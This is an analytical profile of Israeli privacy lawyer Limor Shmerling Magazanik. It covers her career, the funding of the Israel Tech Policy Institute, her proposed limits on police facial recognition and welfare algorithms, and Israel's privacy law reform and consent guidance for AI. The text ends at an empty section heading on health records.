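# Limor Shmerling Magazanik on AI regulation, privacy and data governance in Israel

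## Who is Limor Shmerling Magazanik, and which texts show her views?

Limor Shmerling Magazanik is an Israeli lawyer who works on privacy, data governance and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). She spent a decade at Israel's Privacy Protection Authority (PPA), the data protection regulator in the Ministry of Justice. From 2018 to 2022 she ran the Israel Tech Policy Institute (ITPI), a Tel Aviv think tank. She later became a policy analyst at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares national policies and agrees common standards. Her subjects include facial recognition, algorithms in welfare services and the use of health records for research.

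Her views are harder to establish than her career because she co-wrote many of the relevant texts, and institutions issued others in their own names while she worked for them. Anyone quoting her view on AI regulation needs to know which job she held at the time and whose name is on the text.

Israel's main data protection statute is the Protection of Privacy Law, which parliament passed in 1981. Amendment 13 to the law took effect on 14 August 2025, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *FPF-Israel Annual recap*. The European Union's counterpart is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The EU treats Israel's law as "adequate", so companies can send personal data from Europe to Israel without extra legal safeguards. Keeping this status gives Israel a lasting reason to keep its rules close to Europe's.

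Soft law means non-binding instruments such as ethical principles, guidance, voluntary standards and the OECD's recommendations to its members. Sector-based regulation leaves AI to the existing regulator of each field, such as health or finance, instead of putting it under one general AI law.

### From enforcement to policy analysis

Shmerling Magazanik holds two law degrees and a master's in literature from Tel Aviv University. She practised corporate, property and banking law, managed products in the high-tech industry and served as legal secretary to the council that oversees cable and satellite broadcasting.

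At the PPA she was first director of licensing and inspection. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's undated biography, *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, she was responsible for administrative enforcement of data protection law over every private and public body in the country, and also enforced the laws on digital signatures and credit data. Cyber Week's 2017 conference profile, *Limor Shmerling*, from when the authority was still called ILITA, adds that she ran investigations and legal proceedings over privacy infringements.

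The authority's reach extends to local government. In September 2026 it fined the municipality of Beit Shemesh 64,000 shekels because a fault in a system run through an outside supplier had left the personal welfare information of 4,600 residents accessible on the city's website, according to *עיריית בית שמש נקנסה בעקבות חשיפת מידע של 4,600 תושבים* (סילון, 2026), a Hebrew report in the business daily Globes. Shmerling Magazanik had left the authority eight years earlier, but her post there already covered municipalities as well as companies.

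In her second PPA post, as director of strategic alliances, she worked with policymakers, other regulators, parliament, the press, universities and teachers to persuade organisations to comply and the public to take notice. Over the decade she also testified before parliamentary committees, founded a data protection forum for the civil service and sat on the committee overseeing Israel's smart ID and biometric identification project. She had therefore seen a state biometric system from the inside before she wrote about facial recognition.

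She moved to ITPI in November 2018. As managing director, she was in charge of the institute's policy agenda and its dealings with regulators, academics and business leaders, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's announcement, *Limor Shmerling Magazanik Joins Israel Tech Policy Institute as Managing Director* (2018). The announcement also contains one of the few direct quotations from her: "I believe Israel can be a leader in developing technologies that enhance privacy protection." Because the quotation comes from a press release, it is limited evidence of her views. At ITPI she no longer had the power to compel anyone, but she could bring officials and companies together, publish reports and answer government consultations.

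ITPI's biography of her says that she was its director until 2022 and would start "this year" as a visiting scholar at Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy. It is unclear exactly when she joined the OECD, but she was on its staff by July 2024, when it published a report on AI and privacy that she had helped to draft.

Out-of-date profiles make her current position unclear. The Milken Innovation Center's *Limor Shmerling Magazanik Research Advisor* still lists her as ITPI's managing director. *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists "OECD, Policy Analyst" at the top and her old ITPI job underneath. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Limor Shmerling Magazanik* describes her fellowship there in the past tense.

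The best dated evidence of her position is Privacy Symposium's *Limor Shmerling Magazanik*, the speaker page for a May 2025 conference, which lists her as a senior policy analyst at the OECD. Her work there covers cooperation between privacy enforcement authorities, health data governance, and putting OECD best practice on AI, data access and digital security into effect. An undated list of experts on the OECD's *How to apply effective governance to harness the benefits of A.I*, which was online in May 2026, places her under "OECD (Data Free Flows with Trust)". The phrase dates from 2019 and refers to the policy of letting data cross borders while managing the resulting privacy and security concerns, as the OECD's *Data free flow with trust* explains. So she was very probably still at the OECD in spring 2026, but no public source from the second half of the year confirms or contradicts that.

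As an OECD analyst, Shmerling Magazanik drafts reports for approval by committees of member states. The resulting recommendations are not legally binding. She can shape the wording of a standard that many countries may follow, but she can't publish an official OECD position that member states reject.

### Who paid for ITPI

ITPI is the Israeli arm of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington non-profit that works on data policy with companies, academics and officials. *FPF Launches Israel Tech Policy Institute* (2018) reports that Jules Polonetsky, the forum's chief executive, and Omer Tene, an Israeli law professor then at the IAPP, founded the institute in June 2018. It was the forum's first regional office. Polonetsky told Chiavetta, in *FPF launches Israel Tech Policy Institute*, that Israel was "in many ways a bridge between the U.S. and Europe", with a European-style privacy law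 and many companies trying out new uses of data. He planned about a dozen events a year, including a roundtable with 40 companies on data from cars. The forum had already co-hosted events with the PPA before Shmerling Magazanik moved from the regulator to the institute.

The Israel Tech Policy Institute (ITPI) and its parent organization are funded largely by business. ITPI's *Who We Are* lists funders including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, the drug maker Teva, the privacy software company BigID and several law firms. ITPI also receives government grants and money from private foundations, it says. More than 200 companies support the parent organization, as do funders such as the US National Science Foundation and the Gates Foundation.

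Some of what a company gets in return is public. The Future of Privacy Forum, ITPI's parent, sells corporate membership in tiers. A company that pays $35,000 gets a seat on the Forum's advisory board, and one that pays $100,000 or more gets periodic consultation with Forum staff on its own programmes and product reviews. These are current prices, and they don't show what anyone paid ITPI between 2018 and 2022.

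ITPI says that it "does not engage in lobbying in Israel or abroad" and that its advisory board, which includes industry supporters, academics and civil society, protects the independence of its staff. The first claim may well be true if lobbying means hiring advocates to work on legislators. But ITPI did lobby in the everyday sense of trying to change the law, since it sent the Ministry of Justice a formal position on how to amend the privacy statute. The board is also a doubtful safeguard of the staff's independence from funders, because funders sit on it.

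Outsiders have made this criticism of the parent organization, FPF. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook, Google Fund Groups Shaping Federal Privacy Debate* (2019) examined seven think tanks that work on privacy, including FPF. It counted $1.5 million in funding for the whole group over the 18 months to the end of 2018, with the real total "undoubtedly much higher". In April 2025 the chairman of the US Senate Commerce Committee questioned FPF's federal grants, cited its comments to several agencies on AI, and wrote that calling itself a mediator "doesn't mean it lacks a point of view".

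Teva has an obvious interest in wider access to health records for research, and BigID gains when regulators favour privacy software. In June 2019 ITPI and its parent launched the Privacy Tech Alliance, which ITPI credits Shmerling Magazanik with initiating. One of the alliance's stated aims, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Privacy Tech Alliance Promotes Innovative Privacy Technologies* (2019), was to "maximize value for innovators and investors". The funding does not prove that a donor dictated any of ITPI's texts, but it is a reason to judge arguments that suit the funders on their merits and to take more seriously any proposed limits that would cost the funders money.

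### What a signature proves

The texts she signed alone are the best evidence of what she thinks, or at least of what she was ready to defend in public. Her signed work includes the 2019 article on facial recognition, the 2020 review of algorithms in welfare services, and the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Using Health Data* (2021), a report on how countries let researchers reuse medical records. Even in these texts, she was writing as the head of an institute with a programme and sponsors.

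A second text on health data is *Supporting health innovation with fair information practice principles*, the report of a workshop that Israel and the OECD held in January 2021. ITPI presents the report as "prepared by" her, and the OECD also published it. Almost the same sentence appears in this report and in *Using Health Data*. In *Using Health Data*, privacy rules build trust while "setting parameters and boundaries" for the collection and sharing of data. In the workshop report, the rules are "creating friction" for the same activities. Quoted alone, the second phrase could suggest that she regards privacy law as a brake on research, and the first could suggest the opposite. The most likely explanation for the difference is that she or others adjusted a shared draft for different readers, so neither phrase alone is strong evidence of her view.

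Texts she wrote with others are weaker evidence of her views, because outsiders can't tell who wrote which part or who compromised. One is a four-author summary of an ITPI event on the EU's data strategy on 19 May 2021. A more important one is *We have a lot of valuable health data* (2025), an OECD article by Girot, Shmerling Magazanik and Sutherland. The three argue that governments should create a clear legal basis for reusing health data in the public interest where asking each patient is impossible or impracticable, provided that strong safeguards are in place.

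The article largely presents the OECD's position, though it reads as a personal argument on its own. The three obstacles it names, fragmented rules, slow approvals and lack of trust, closely match the topics of an OECD policy paper. *Facilitating the secondary use of health data for public interest purposes* examines how far national frameworks converge, how approval procedures could be harmonised and what the public thinks. The article also presents its remedies as what "the OECD recommends". Clarisse Girot, the first signatory, headed the unit in which Shmerling Magazanik was working in 2024. By signing, Shmerling Magazanik publicly supported the organisation's position, but it is unclear whether she would have gone further, or less far, if she had been writing only for herself.

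She helped produce some texts without being named as an author. In the foreword to *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024), the OECD names her among six staff members who led the drafting, together with Winston Maxwell, a professor in Paris and "a major contributor". A committee of member governments then approved the text. She plainly knows the material and presumably wrote some of the sentences, but readers can't tell which. In a related OECD blog post, *Six crucial policy considerations for AI, data governance, and privacy*, the authors thank her for contributing to the writing, but a disclaimer attributes the opinions "solely" to the authors, which excludes her.

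The remaining texts are positions that an institution issued in its own name. One is ITPI's filing of 21 December 2020 on amending the Protection of Privacy Law, which ITPI lists on its *Digital economy* page. The institute's website can mislead about whose position a text states, because it lists a Hebrew post under "Blogs by Limor" although the post's title describes it as the institute's comments on amending Israel's Statistics Ordinance.

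She directed the policy agenda at ITPI, so it is fair to hold her responsible for what the institute told the government, and she probably agreed with the core of it. An OECD analyst has no such control, so an unsigned OECD paper on health data is evidence of the OECD's views rather than hers, even when the subject falls within her portfolio.

The main texts, by date:

| Date | Text | Her part |
|---|---|---|
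| 2019 | Article on facial recognition | Signed |
| 2020 | Review of algorithms in welfare services | Credited as author |
| 21 December 2020 | Filing on the Protection of Privacy Law, Israel Tech Policy Institute | Headed the institute |
| January 2021 (workshop) | Report on the OECD–Israel health data workshop, Israel Tech Policy Institute | "Prepared by" her |
| February 2021 | *Using Health Data*, Israel Tech Policy Institute | Credited as author |
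| May 2021 (event) | Summary of an event on the EU data strategy, Israel Tech Policy Institute | One of four authors |
| July 2024 | *AI, data governance and privacy*, OECD | One of six staff who led the drafting |
| Undated, after the 2024 report | Blog post on six policy considerations, OECD | Thanked for contributing |
| September 2025 | *We have a lot of valuable health data*, Girot and colleagues | One of three authors |

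## What limits has she proposed for facial recognition and welfare algorithms?

Shmerling Magazanik's fullest statement on police cameras is a November 2019 newspaper article she wrote with Noam Rosen, a lawyer and policy counsel at ITPI. A year later she contributed to a long Hebrew review of algorithms in welfare services. Its main author was Sivan Tamir, a senior researcher at the institute who specialises in law and bioethics. In both texts, she and her co-authors assume that the state will use the technology and concentrate on the conditions for using it.

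### Conditions for police cameras

Shmerling Magazanik and Rosen (2019), in *Can Facial Recognition Technologies, Privacy, and the Freedom of Expression Co-Exist?*, begin with Hong Kong, where the government had just banned masks at demonstrations so that police could identify protesters. They explain that face recognition software builds a profile of a face, compares it with images of people whose names are known, and estimates the probability that two faces belong to the same person. Someone has to decide how high that probability must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more people who merely look like them.

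Their main worry is protest. They argue that people feel free to march for an unpopular cause when they are anonymous, and that some will stay at home if a camera can identify them, even if no punishment follows. It is unclear how firmly the authors hold this view. The newspaper version says people "will likely refrain" from demonstrating, but *Between Hong Kong and Tel Aviv*, the Israel Tech Policy Institute's version of the article, omits "likely". Neither version cites a study that measured the effect. The authors also note that telling the public where the cameras are, which is meant to soften the intrusion, might itself keep people away.

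They want the legislature to protect privacy and free expression while letting the public benefit from the technology. Of the police they ask the following:

- State the purpose, and use face recognition only where the public would be in real danger without it.
- Collect only data that is accurate, relevant and essential to that purpose, and use it for nothing else.
- Delete the biometric data when a search for a specific person finds no match.
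- Appoint a human examiner to check every match before anyone acts on it.
- Keep the information secure.
- Follow the existing rules on surveillance cameras in public places.

The danger condition would restrict the police most, because it would rule out routine scanning of a peaceful march. But the authors name no judge or regulator to decide whether the danger is real. They also set no accuracy standard, although they warn that some programs produce more false matches for women and people of colour.

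### How much work the human examiner has to do

An example with invented figures shows why the check on matches matters. Suppose the police scan 50,000 faces at an event where 10 wanted people are present. The system detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 49,990 × 0.001 ≈ 50

Of the 59 alerts the police get, only 9, about 15%, point to a wanted person. The software wrongly flags just one innocent person in a thousand, but innocent people so outnumber wanted people in the crowd that most alerts are false.

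The examiner therefore has to reject 50 of the 59 alerts and keep the other nine. That is hard because the software has picked out the innocent people who look most like someone on the list. If the examiner wrongly accepts one false alert in ten, the police will stop five innocent people. A second look at the same two pictures may not be enough, so the examiner needs time and, ideally, other information about the person.

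The deletion rule clearly covers the people whom the system never flagged, but Shmerling Magazanik and Rosen don't say whether the police must also delete the data of the 50 people whom the system flagged and the examiner then cleared.

### The British ruling behind the argument

The authors cite a recent British case to show that police can use the technology lawfully. They attribute the ruling to the "U.K. Supreme Court" and stress that the police had carried out a privacy impact assessment beforehand, which is a study of the risks to people's privacy and how to reduce them.

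They named the wrong court. The ruling came from a Divisional Court of the High Court, which on 4 September 2019 dismissed a challenge to a South Wales Police pilot project by Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff. As a first-instance decision open to appeal, it was a much weaker precedent than a Supreme Court judgment. Bridges appealed, and in August 2020, nine months after the article came out, the Court of Appeal unanimously found for him on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police accepted the result, and the case went no further.

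The judges held that the pilot lacked a sufficient legal basis, because no clear rules said where the police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. They also found fault with the impact assessment, cited in the article as good practice, because the police had written it on the assumption that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life. The judges found that the police had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, though they saw no clear evidence that it was.

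The judges agreed with the lower court that the use of the cameras was proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. This part of the ruling helps the authors, since it leaves room for police to scan faces under proper limits.

The South Wales case gives less support to their list of limits. The system already deleted faces automatically when it found no match, and a person, usually a police officer, reviewed each alert. The police therefore had two of the article's main safeguards in place and still broke the law. Shmerling Magazanik and Rosen warn that the authorities might compile blacklists but propose no rule on whom the police may list. The South Wales watchlists held 400 to 800 people, including some "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. At the invented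 error rate above, that would mean about 500 false alerts.

### Israel's police camera bill

In July 2021 the Israeli government published a draft law on police cameras because the police had been running Hawk-Eye, a surveillance system that reads licence plates, without legal authority. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) and the group Privacy Israel had petitioned the High Court of Justice, which ordered the state to legislate, as ACRI's *"Surveillance Law" Memorandum* (2021) recounts. The draft also covered face recognition and would have let the minister authorise further systems without telling the public.

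The reply from the Israel Tech Policy Institute (ITPI) was tougher than the 2019 article that Shmerling Magazanik signed. *ITPI Comments on the draft bill to authorize law enforcement's use* calls for a court order before the police use such systems, a risk assessment before they introduce any new one, and a ban on using the resulting information as the sole evidence. It also calls for separate rules for each technology, because a plate reader and a face recognition system fail in different ways. Rivki Dvash, a senior fellow, wrote the position while Shmerling Magazanik ran the institute, but the 2019 article does not call for a court order.

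Her former employer, the PPA, also objected. The lawyers Ravia and Hammer report that the authority thought the draft's restrictions were insufficient. Under the draft, the police could have worked out the location of anyone on camera, suspect or not, and used the footage for much broader purposes than those that justified installing the cameras. The PPA also feared that people who believe they are constantly watched will stop exercising their civil rights, which is the article's argument about protest.

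Civil society groups went further. ACRI argued that the law should not permit police face recognition in public places at all, and objected that the police would approve and oversee their own use of Hawk-Eye. Shwartz-Altshuler and Cahane of the Israel Democracy Institute, a Jerusalem think tank, pointed out in *Biometric and Facial Recognition Bill* that the government had offered no facts to show that the police needed the systems or that the systems worked. Because the draft also allowed cameras for enforcing bans on entering public places, they thought the cameras could be used against demonstrators.

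The government presented the cameras as a way to fight crime. According to the bill's explanatory notes, quoted by Ravia and Hammer (2023) in *Israeli Legislation Committee Endorses a Bill for Facial Recognition Cameras*, cameras that recognise a suspect in real time or in recorded footage help the police establish who and where the suspect is. In September 2023, during a crime wave in Arab communities, a committee of ministers backed a new version of the bill. The attorney general had approved its constitutionality, and it required annual reports to parliament. Critics still objected that the police would decide on the cameras, use them and supervise themselves, as כביר (2023) reported in *חוק המצלמות מחסל את הזכות לפרטיות*, in the business daily Calcalist.

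The law that Israel published in January 2024 covers cameras that identify objects, such as vehicles, but not faces, although JNS's *Israeli government backs bill to use facial recognition tech* had predicted that the committee's support would "all but guarantee" the bill's passage. The law therefore treats the two technologies separately, whether or not anyone was following ITPI's advice.

In March 2025 the Knesset member Zvika Fogel tried to revive the missing part with a private bill, *הצעת חוק לתיקון פקודת המשטרה (מערכת צילום ביומטרית)* (2025). Some of its terms resemble the article's safeguards. The police could add a person to the real-time alert list only if they had specific information about that person, and the system could keep identifications made from old footage for only 72 hours. But the permitted purposes again include enforcing bans on entering public places, which falls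 well short of "real danger". After a camera has run for a year, an authorised officer could keep extending its use by three months at a time. The new clauses do not require a person to check each match, although the government would have to issue regulations before the police used any type of system, and those regulations could add this requirement.

In the 2019 article, Shmerling Magazanik and Rosen observed that privacy laws often exempt the police from liability for reasonable intrusions. The bill's explanatory notes also weaken this point. Fogel concedes there that Israel's exemption does not by itself authorize the police to intrude. The police need a law that sets out what they may do, which is close to what the British judges held.

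Fogel's bill appears to have stalled, with no sign of a later vote. Two narrower Knesset proposals, both titled *הצעת חוק לתיקון פקודת המשטרה (הצבת מערכת צילום ביומטרית לצורך מניעת אלימות)* (2025), would temporarily allow biometric cameras at sports grounds. Ettinger (2026) reports in *Coalition races to pass flagship bills before Knesset term ends* that by 5 July 2026 parliament was two weeks from its election recess and the governing coalition was pushing judicial, draft, kosher and media bills.

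### Algorithms in welfare services

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Tamir and Shmerling Magazanik, 2020) covers algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, software that supports or replaces human decisions about people. ITPI published the review with Joint-Elka, a branch of the Jewish aid organisation JDC that works with Israeli public services. The credits list Tamir as author and Shmerling Magazanik as "writing contributor". Notes on added emphasis carry only Tamir's initials, so Tamir probably did most of the drafting.

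The review covers six foreign experiences:

| Place | What the system did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several British councils | Guided decisions on benefits, child protection and school places | Councils stopped using the systems after privacy concerns and wrongly delayed payments |
| Hillingdon, London | Combined police, health, school and welfare data to find areas where young people were at risk | Tamir and Shmerling Magazanik call it a success but give no outcome figures |
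| Denmark | Profiled unemployed people to predict who would stay out of work | The attempt failed, and critics attacked the lack of transparency |
| Gladsaxe, Denmark | Gave families risk points to find vulnerable children early | Authorities suspended the scheme |
| Illinois | Scored children's risk of serious injury or death | Authorities stopped using it |
| Arkansas | Replaced nurses' home visits in setting hours of home care | A court ended its use |

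In Gladsaxe, a missed doctor's appointment counted for 1,000 risk points, twice as many as unemployment, and mental illness counted for 3,000. The Illinois system gave 4,100 children a 90% or higher probability of death or serious harm. If those scores had been accurate, nearly 3,700 of the children would have died or been seriously harmed. Yet the system failed to predict actual deaths of children whose families the authorities had already investigated several times. In Arkansas, the algorithm rated a person with an amputated foot as having no foot problems. Some disabled people there lost so many hours of care that they went without food or medicine for long periods, and officials admitted in court that they could not explain how the system worked.

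This evidence gives only weak support for adoption. Tamir and Shmerling Magazanik still expect the benefits to spread as governments learn from their mistakes, and *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the Israel Tech Policy Institute's English abstract, refers to "the inevitability" of AI in government services. Five of the six cases are evidence against that forecast.

The benefits they have in mind are plausible. Software can take over repetitive paperwork and leave social workers more time for people. It can flag a child whom an overstretched department would miss, and it can treat similar applicants in different towns alike, when two officials might disagree.

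They weigh this against the difficulty of contesting a decision that nobody can explain, and against an "accountability gap" in which the ministry and the supplier can each blame the other. Bias is also hard to remove. If programmers delete race from the data, neighbourhood may act as a proxy for it, and if they delete sex from a prediction of reoffending, women can get risk scores that are too high. One faulty system can also repeat its mistake across a whole population, which no single official could do. The authors concede that human officials may be just as biased and that nobody has compared the two properly.

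### What they would require of a welfare ministry

Before adopting a system, a ministry should compare its full cost, including the cost of errors, with that of the human service it would replace. It should also justify the choice and test the algorithm for fairness. If the public gains no clear benefit, or if the harm to people's rights is unnecessary or disproportionate, the ministry should drop the plan. The review therefore includes grounds for rejecting a system, which the 2019 article lacks.

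At the design stage, they prefer that the state build the system itself, or at least take a large part in building it, with social workers and their clients involved. This advice could mean less business for ITPI's technology funders. Where citizens use the system directly, the ministry must keep a non-digital alternative for people who can't manage the digital one.

They also ask what the software should show the social worker. A risk score looks authoritative, as if the machine had measured the danger more precisely than a person could. A written alert that explains the grounds for concern leaves more room for judgment. They cite the London borough of Hackney, which developed its tool with advice from social workers and had it produce a report instead of a score. For predictions of risk, they want software to support decisions but never make them.

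Once the system is running, staff should monitor its decisions and correct its errors. The ministry should set up an appeal procedure and tell people about it. People should be able to appeal decisions that software only supported as well as those it made.

Keeping a "human in the loop" is the weakest of these protections, partly because of automation bias. Tamir and Shmerling Magazanik themselves describe this tendency of people who work with such systems to trust the machine over their own professional judgment. It could also affect the police examiner in the 2019 article, who sees a high match score before looking at the faces.

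### Welfare AI in 2026

Israel's Welfare Ministry has since introduced a more modest system. i24NEWS's *The end of bureaucratic delays?* describes "Revach", a closed system in which staff use a chat tool and AI agents to find procedures, laws and entitlements. The ministry also expects it to summarise emails, extract information from documents and remove identifying details. The ministry developed Revach with the government's National Digital Agency and says the technology does not replace professionals.

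As described, Revach doesn't score families or decide who gets a benefit, so it avoids the worst dangers in the review. But if the chat tool misses an entitlement and a busy social worker trusts the answer, the client loses money and may never know there is something to appeal. i24NEWS gives no error rates for the system, and it notes that the State Comptroller, Israel's government auditor, had recently found serious gaps in the quality of public-sector data.

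JDC, whose Israeli branch co-published the 2020 review, also funded a new study on the subject. For *Fairness in Publicly Funded Services*, a report from the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute in Jerusalem, Porzycki, Livni Navon and Feinstein (2026) reviewed research and official documents and interviewed three AI experts. They agree with much of the earlier advice, including careful pilots and solutions fitted to each system. But they argue that principles and risk assessments are not enough, and that officials must start by defining fairness for each system because early design decisions limit what can be fixed later. Tamir and Shmerling Magazanik had recommended testing algorithms for fairness but had not asked officials to define it first.

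The choice matters, as another invented example shows. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 children, with 100 at risk in the first and 20 in the second. A tool finds 80% of the children at risk in each group and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In the first group it produces 80 correct flags and 45 false ones, so 64% of flagged children are at risk. In the second it produces 16 correct flags and 49 false ones, so only about 25% are. A ministry that wants equal error rates would call this tool fair, but one that wants a flag to indicate the same likelihood of risk in both groups would have to reject it.

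## How does her work use privacy law to govern data and AI?

The safeguards that Shmerling Magazanik and her co-authors proposed for police cameras and welfare software are binding only if a law requires them. The Protection of Privacy Law is the obvious candidate because it covers personal data in almost any computer system. She took part in the debate over how to modernise it.

### The 2020 filing

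On 29 November 2020 the Ministry of Justice invited the public to suggest amendments, asking where the law protected people too little and where it imposed too much bureaucracy on organisations, according to Mondaq's *Call for submissions*. ITPI responded on 21 December. Dvash (2021), in *Review of the Israeli Protection of Privacy Bill (Amendment 14), 2021*, credits the response to Shmerling Magazanik, so the response is better evidence of her views than the institute's unsigned papers.

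According to Dvash, the Israel Tech Policy Institute (ITPI) called for urgent reform on two grounds. An outdated law gave Israelis weak protection for the data that the state and companies held about them, and Israeli companies needed rules closer to the emerging global standard to exchange data with other countries. Neither Dvash nor ITPI's own summary lists the individual recommendations, so the later reform can be compared only with these two aims.

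Parliament had made no major change to the law since 1996. A company had to register any database that covered more than 10,000 people or held sensitive information, and might then have to wait up to 90 days before using it. The PPA could fine a corporation only NIS 10,000 to 25,000, so a company that misused the records of a million people would pay at most 2.5 agorot (hundredths of a shekel) per person.

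Dvash thought registration did little for privacy and took effort away from measures that would help. Dvash also warned that a central register of large and sensitive databases could help criminals choose targets. As the PPA's former director of licensing and inspection, Shmerling Magazanik would have known the system well, but it is unclear whether she made the same arguments in the filing.

### What the reform changed

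Amendment 13 passed in August 2024 and took effect a year later. *Overview of Amendment No. 13 to the Israeli Privacy Law* (Dvash, 2024) shows that it mostly strengthened enforcement and left the underlying rules much as they were. The Library of Congress' *Israel* (2025) overstates the change when it describes the amendment as bringing Israeli law into line with EU standards.

Fines can now reach 5% of annual turnover, according to IAPP's *Charting its own path*. A company with a turnover of NIS 100 million could be fined up to NIS 5 million, 200 times the old maximum. People can also sue for up to NIS 10,000 without proving damage, for example if a company refuses to let them see their data. Some organisations must appoint a data protection officer.

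Most private companies no longer have to register their databases. Public authorities still do, and so do direct marketing services with data on more than 10,000 people. Dvash gives the example of an official who organises an awareness day for people with special needs and wants to list the participants in a spreadsheet. The official may have to register the spreadsheet and wait up to 60 days before using it.

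The police, the army and the security services each supervise their own compliance through an employee who reports to the head of the body and receives professional guidance from the PPA. The amendment is therefore a weaker check on police cameras than on a shop's customer records.

Parliament left out new legal grounds for using data, wider rights for individuals and compulsory privacy impact assessments. As Dvash points out, the new data protection officers therefore have few substantive rules to apply. Ben Israel (2025) expects the next amendment to deal with legal grounds and to add a right to have data erased.

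Some Israelis already have wider rights because of regulations that parliament approved in 2023 to preserve the EU's recognition of Israeli law. The regulations protect everyone in a database that contains some data from the European Economic Area, including people whose own data came from Israel. Two Israelis can therefore have different rights over the same kind of record, depending on whether it is stored with European data.

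The reform partly met both of ITPI's aims. It gave citizens a regulator that can impose serious penalties, but few new rights. It also removed most of the registration burden on companies, though they still lack legal grounds that their European competitors use. Little of this can be credited to the filing, because an official team had recommended less registration and stronger enforcement in 2007, and in 2020 the government had its own plan for three reform bills, which Mondaq's *Draft bill to amend the Israeli privacy law* describes.

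### Why consent is a weak basis for AI

Israeli law recognises only two lawful grounds for using personal data, informed consent and specific legal authorisation, as the law firm AYR explains in *Israel's Privacy Authority Issues Landmark Guidance on Consent* (2026). The GDPR has six, and according to the OECD, regulators and companies generally consider one of them, "legitimate interests", the most suitable for generative AI.

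Suppose an online shop has ten years of orders and wants to train a model to predict what its customers will buy. In the EU, the shop can try to show that its interest is legitimate, that it needs the data, and that the effect on customers is not disproportionate. In Israel, it needs its customers' consent unless a law authorises the use. If it goes ahead without either, it can hope to defend itself under section 18 of the privacy law.

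Section 18 gives a defence to people who infringed someone's privacy in good faith for certain reasons, such as a legal or professional duty, a legitimate personal interest or the lawful pursuit of their occupation. The infringement must also be proportionate. But the shop can use this defence only once it has been accused of breaking the law, so it can't be sure in advance that it may train the model.

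Consent works poorly in this case. The customers agreed ten years ago to have their orders delivered, and nobody told them about the model. If the shop asks them now, many won't answer. A developer who collects text from the public web may have no way to contact the people whose data it contains. A model can also infer facts that people never disclosed. The OECD cites research in which language models deduced personal attributes from forum and social media posts with high accuracy and at low cost.

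Even when a company can ask for consent, few people read what they accept. While Shmerling Magazanik was still at the regulator, The Jerusalem Post reported that people would need 201 hours a year to read all the contracts they agree to, a figure it attributed to a study by her.

The attribution is probably wrong. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University published the same number in 2008, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. They estimated how long an average American internet user would need each year to read the privacy policies of the websites they visited. Shmerling Magazanik may have been quoting it. The estimate is a poor guide to what Israelis accept today, because it covers only privacy policies and dates from before most people had smartphones.

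Better evidence came from Dima Epstein, a communication researcher at the Hebrew University, at an Israel Tech Policy Institute event in May 2025. According to the institute's *Webinar Summary*, Epstein described research on how people protect their privacy from other people and from institutions such as companies and governments. People who understood privacy better did more to protect themselves from other people, but no more to protect themselves from institutions. They were also less likely to believe that they could protect their privacy. Epstein concluded that it is unfair to make individuals responsible for protecting their own privacy.

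Shmerling Magazanik's view of consent in general is less clear. In February 2022 she moderated a panel on legal grounds for using data, which included Clarisse Girot, who later headed her unit at the OECD. In *Comparative Look at Models of Data Protection*, Patel and Matheson report the panel's observation that many international businesses rely on consent because most countries accept it, but they don't report any opinion of hers.

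### The regulator's guidance and its critics

The PPA tried to make consent more meaningful in a 2025 draft opinion, which Dan Or-Hof, a privacy lawyer, criticized at the same ITPI event. The draft said that people must consent of their own "free will", which Or-Hof considered too vague for a company to apply. It also made companies work harder to justify relying on implied consent, although the statute expressly allows it. Parliament had dealt with the definition of consent three times, most recently in Amendment 13, without adding free will or a right to withdraw. Or-Hof also doubted that the extra cost would make anyone better informed.

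Or-Hof and Dvash both wanted the PPA to use section 18 more. The authority could publish a list of purposes it regards as legitimate, such as preventing fraud or protecting a network from attack, so that companies would know what it accepts. Dvash would still require consent in some cases, depending on who the person is, what uses they would reasonably expect and whether they have a real alternative if they refuse.

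Or-Hof advises companies and ITPI takes money from them, so it is unsurprising that Or-Hof and ITPI prefer a more flexible rule. Epstein's research supports their diagnosis, but it doesn't show that companies should have more freedom. If people can't protect themselves by refusing consent, the law could instead impose stricter duties on whoever uses the data.

The PPA's final opinion of February 2026 partly met the critics' demands. It confirmed that implied consent remains lawful if people were properly informed, could expect the use and had a genuine chance to object. AYR notes that "legitimate interest" or a similar phrase appears four times in the final text and never in the draft. But the PPA uses such phrases only to explain the section 18 defences, so companies still cannot rely on legitimate interest as a separate legal ground.

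The list of cases that require explicit consent is more important for AI. It includes using data for a secondary purpose outside the original context, and creating profiles that go beyond what people would reasonably expect. The online shop would probably need its customers' active agreement for both. The authority did not make impact assessments compulsory, though AYR thinks they would help a company that has to prove its use of data was proportionate.

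The PPA had already published a draft guideline on AI, dated 28 April 2025. Ravia and Hammer (2025), in *Israel*, explain that the regulator applies privacy law to every stage of an AI system's development and use, and to the personal information the system generates. A false or inferred statement about someone's health could therefore come under the law even if no one entered it into a database. In a second update, Ravia and Hammer report that organisations would also have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, what data it processes and how it processes that data.

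The PPA intends to base enforcement on the guideline, according to EBN's *Draft Guidance from the Israeli Privacy Protection Authority* (2025). The guideline also shows the gap in the statute. Companies need a legal ground at every stage, and for most of them that means consent. FPF Israel (2026), the current name of Shmerling Magazanik's former institute, reports that it sent the PPA detailed comments. She had left by then, so the comments are not evidence of her view. It is unclear whether the PPA has issued a final version.

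On 9 July 2026 the authority published recommendations for the personal use of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with whatever tools they can access. The law firm Gornitzky argues that the same risks apply even more strongly to organisations.

### Health records

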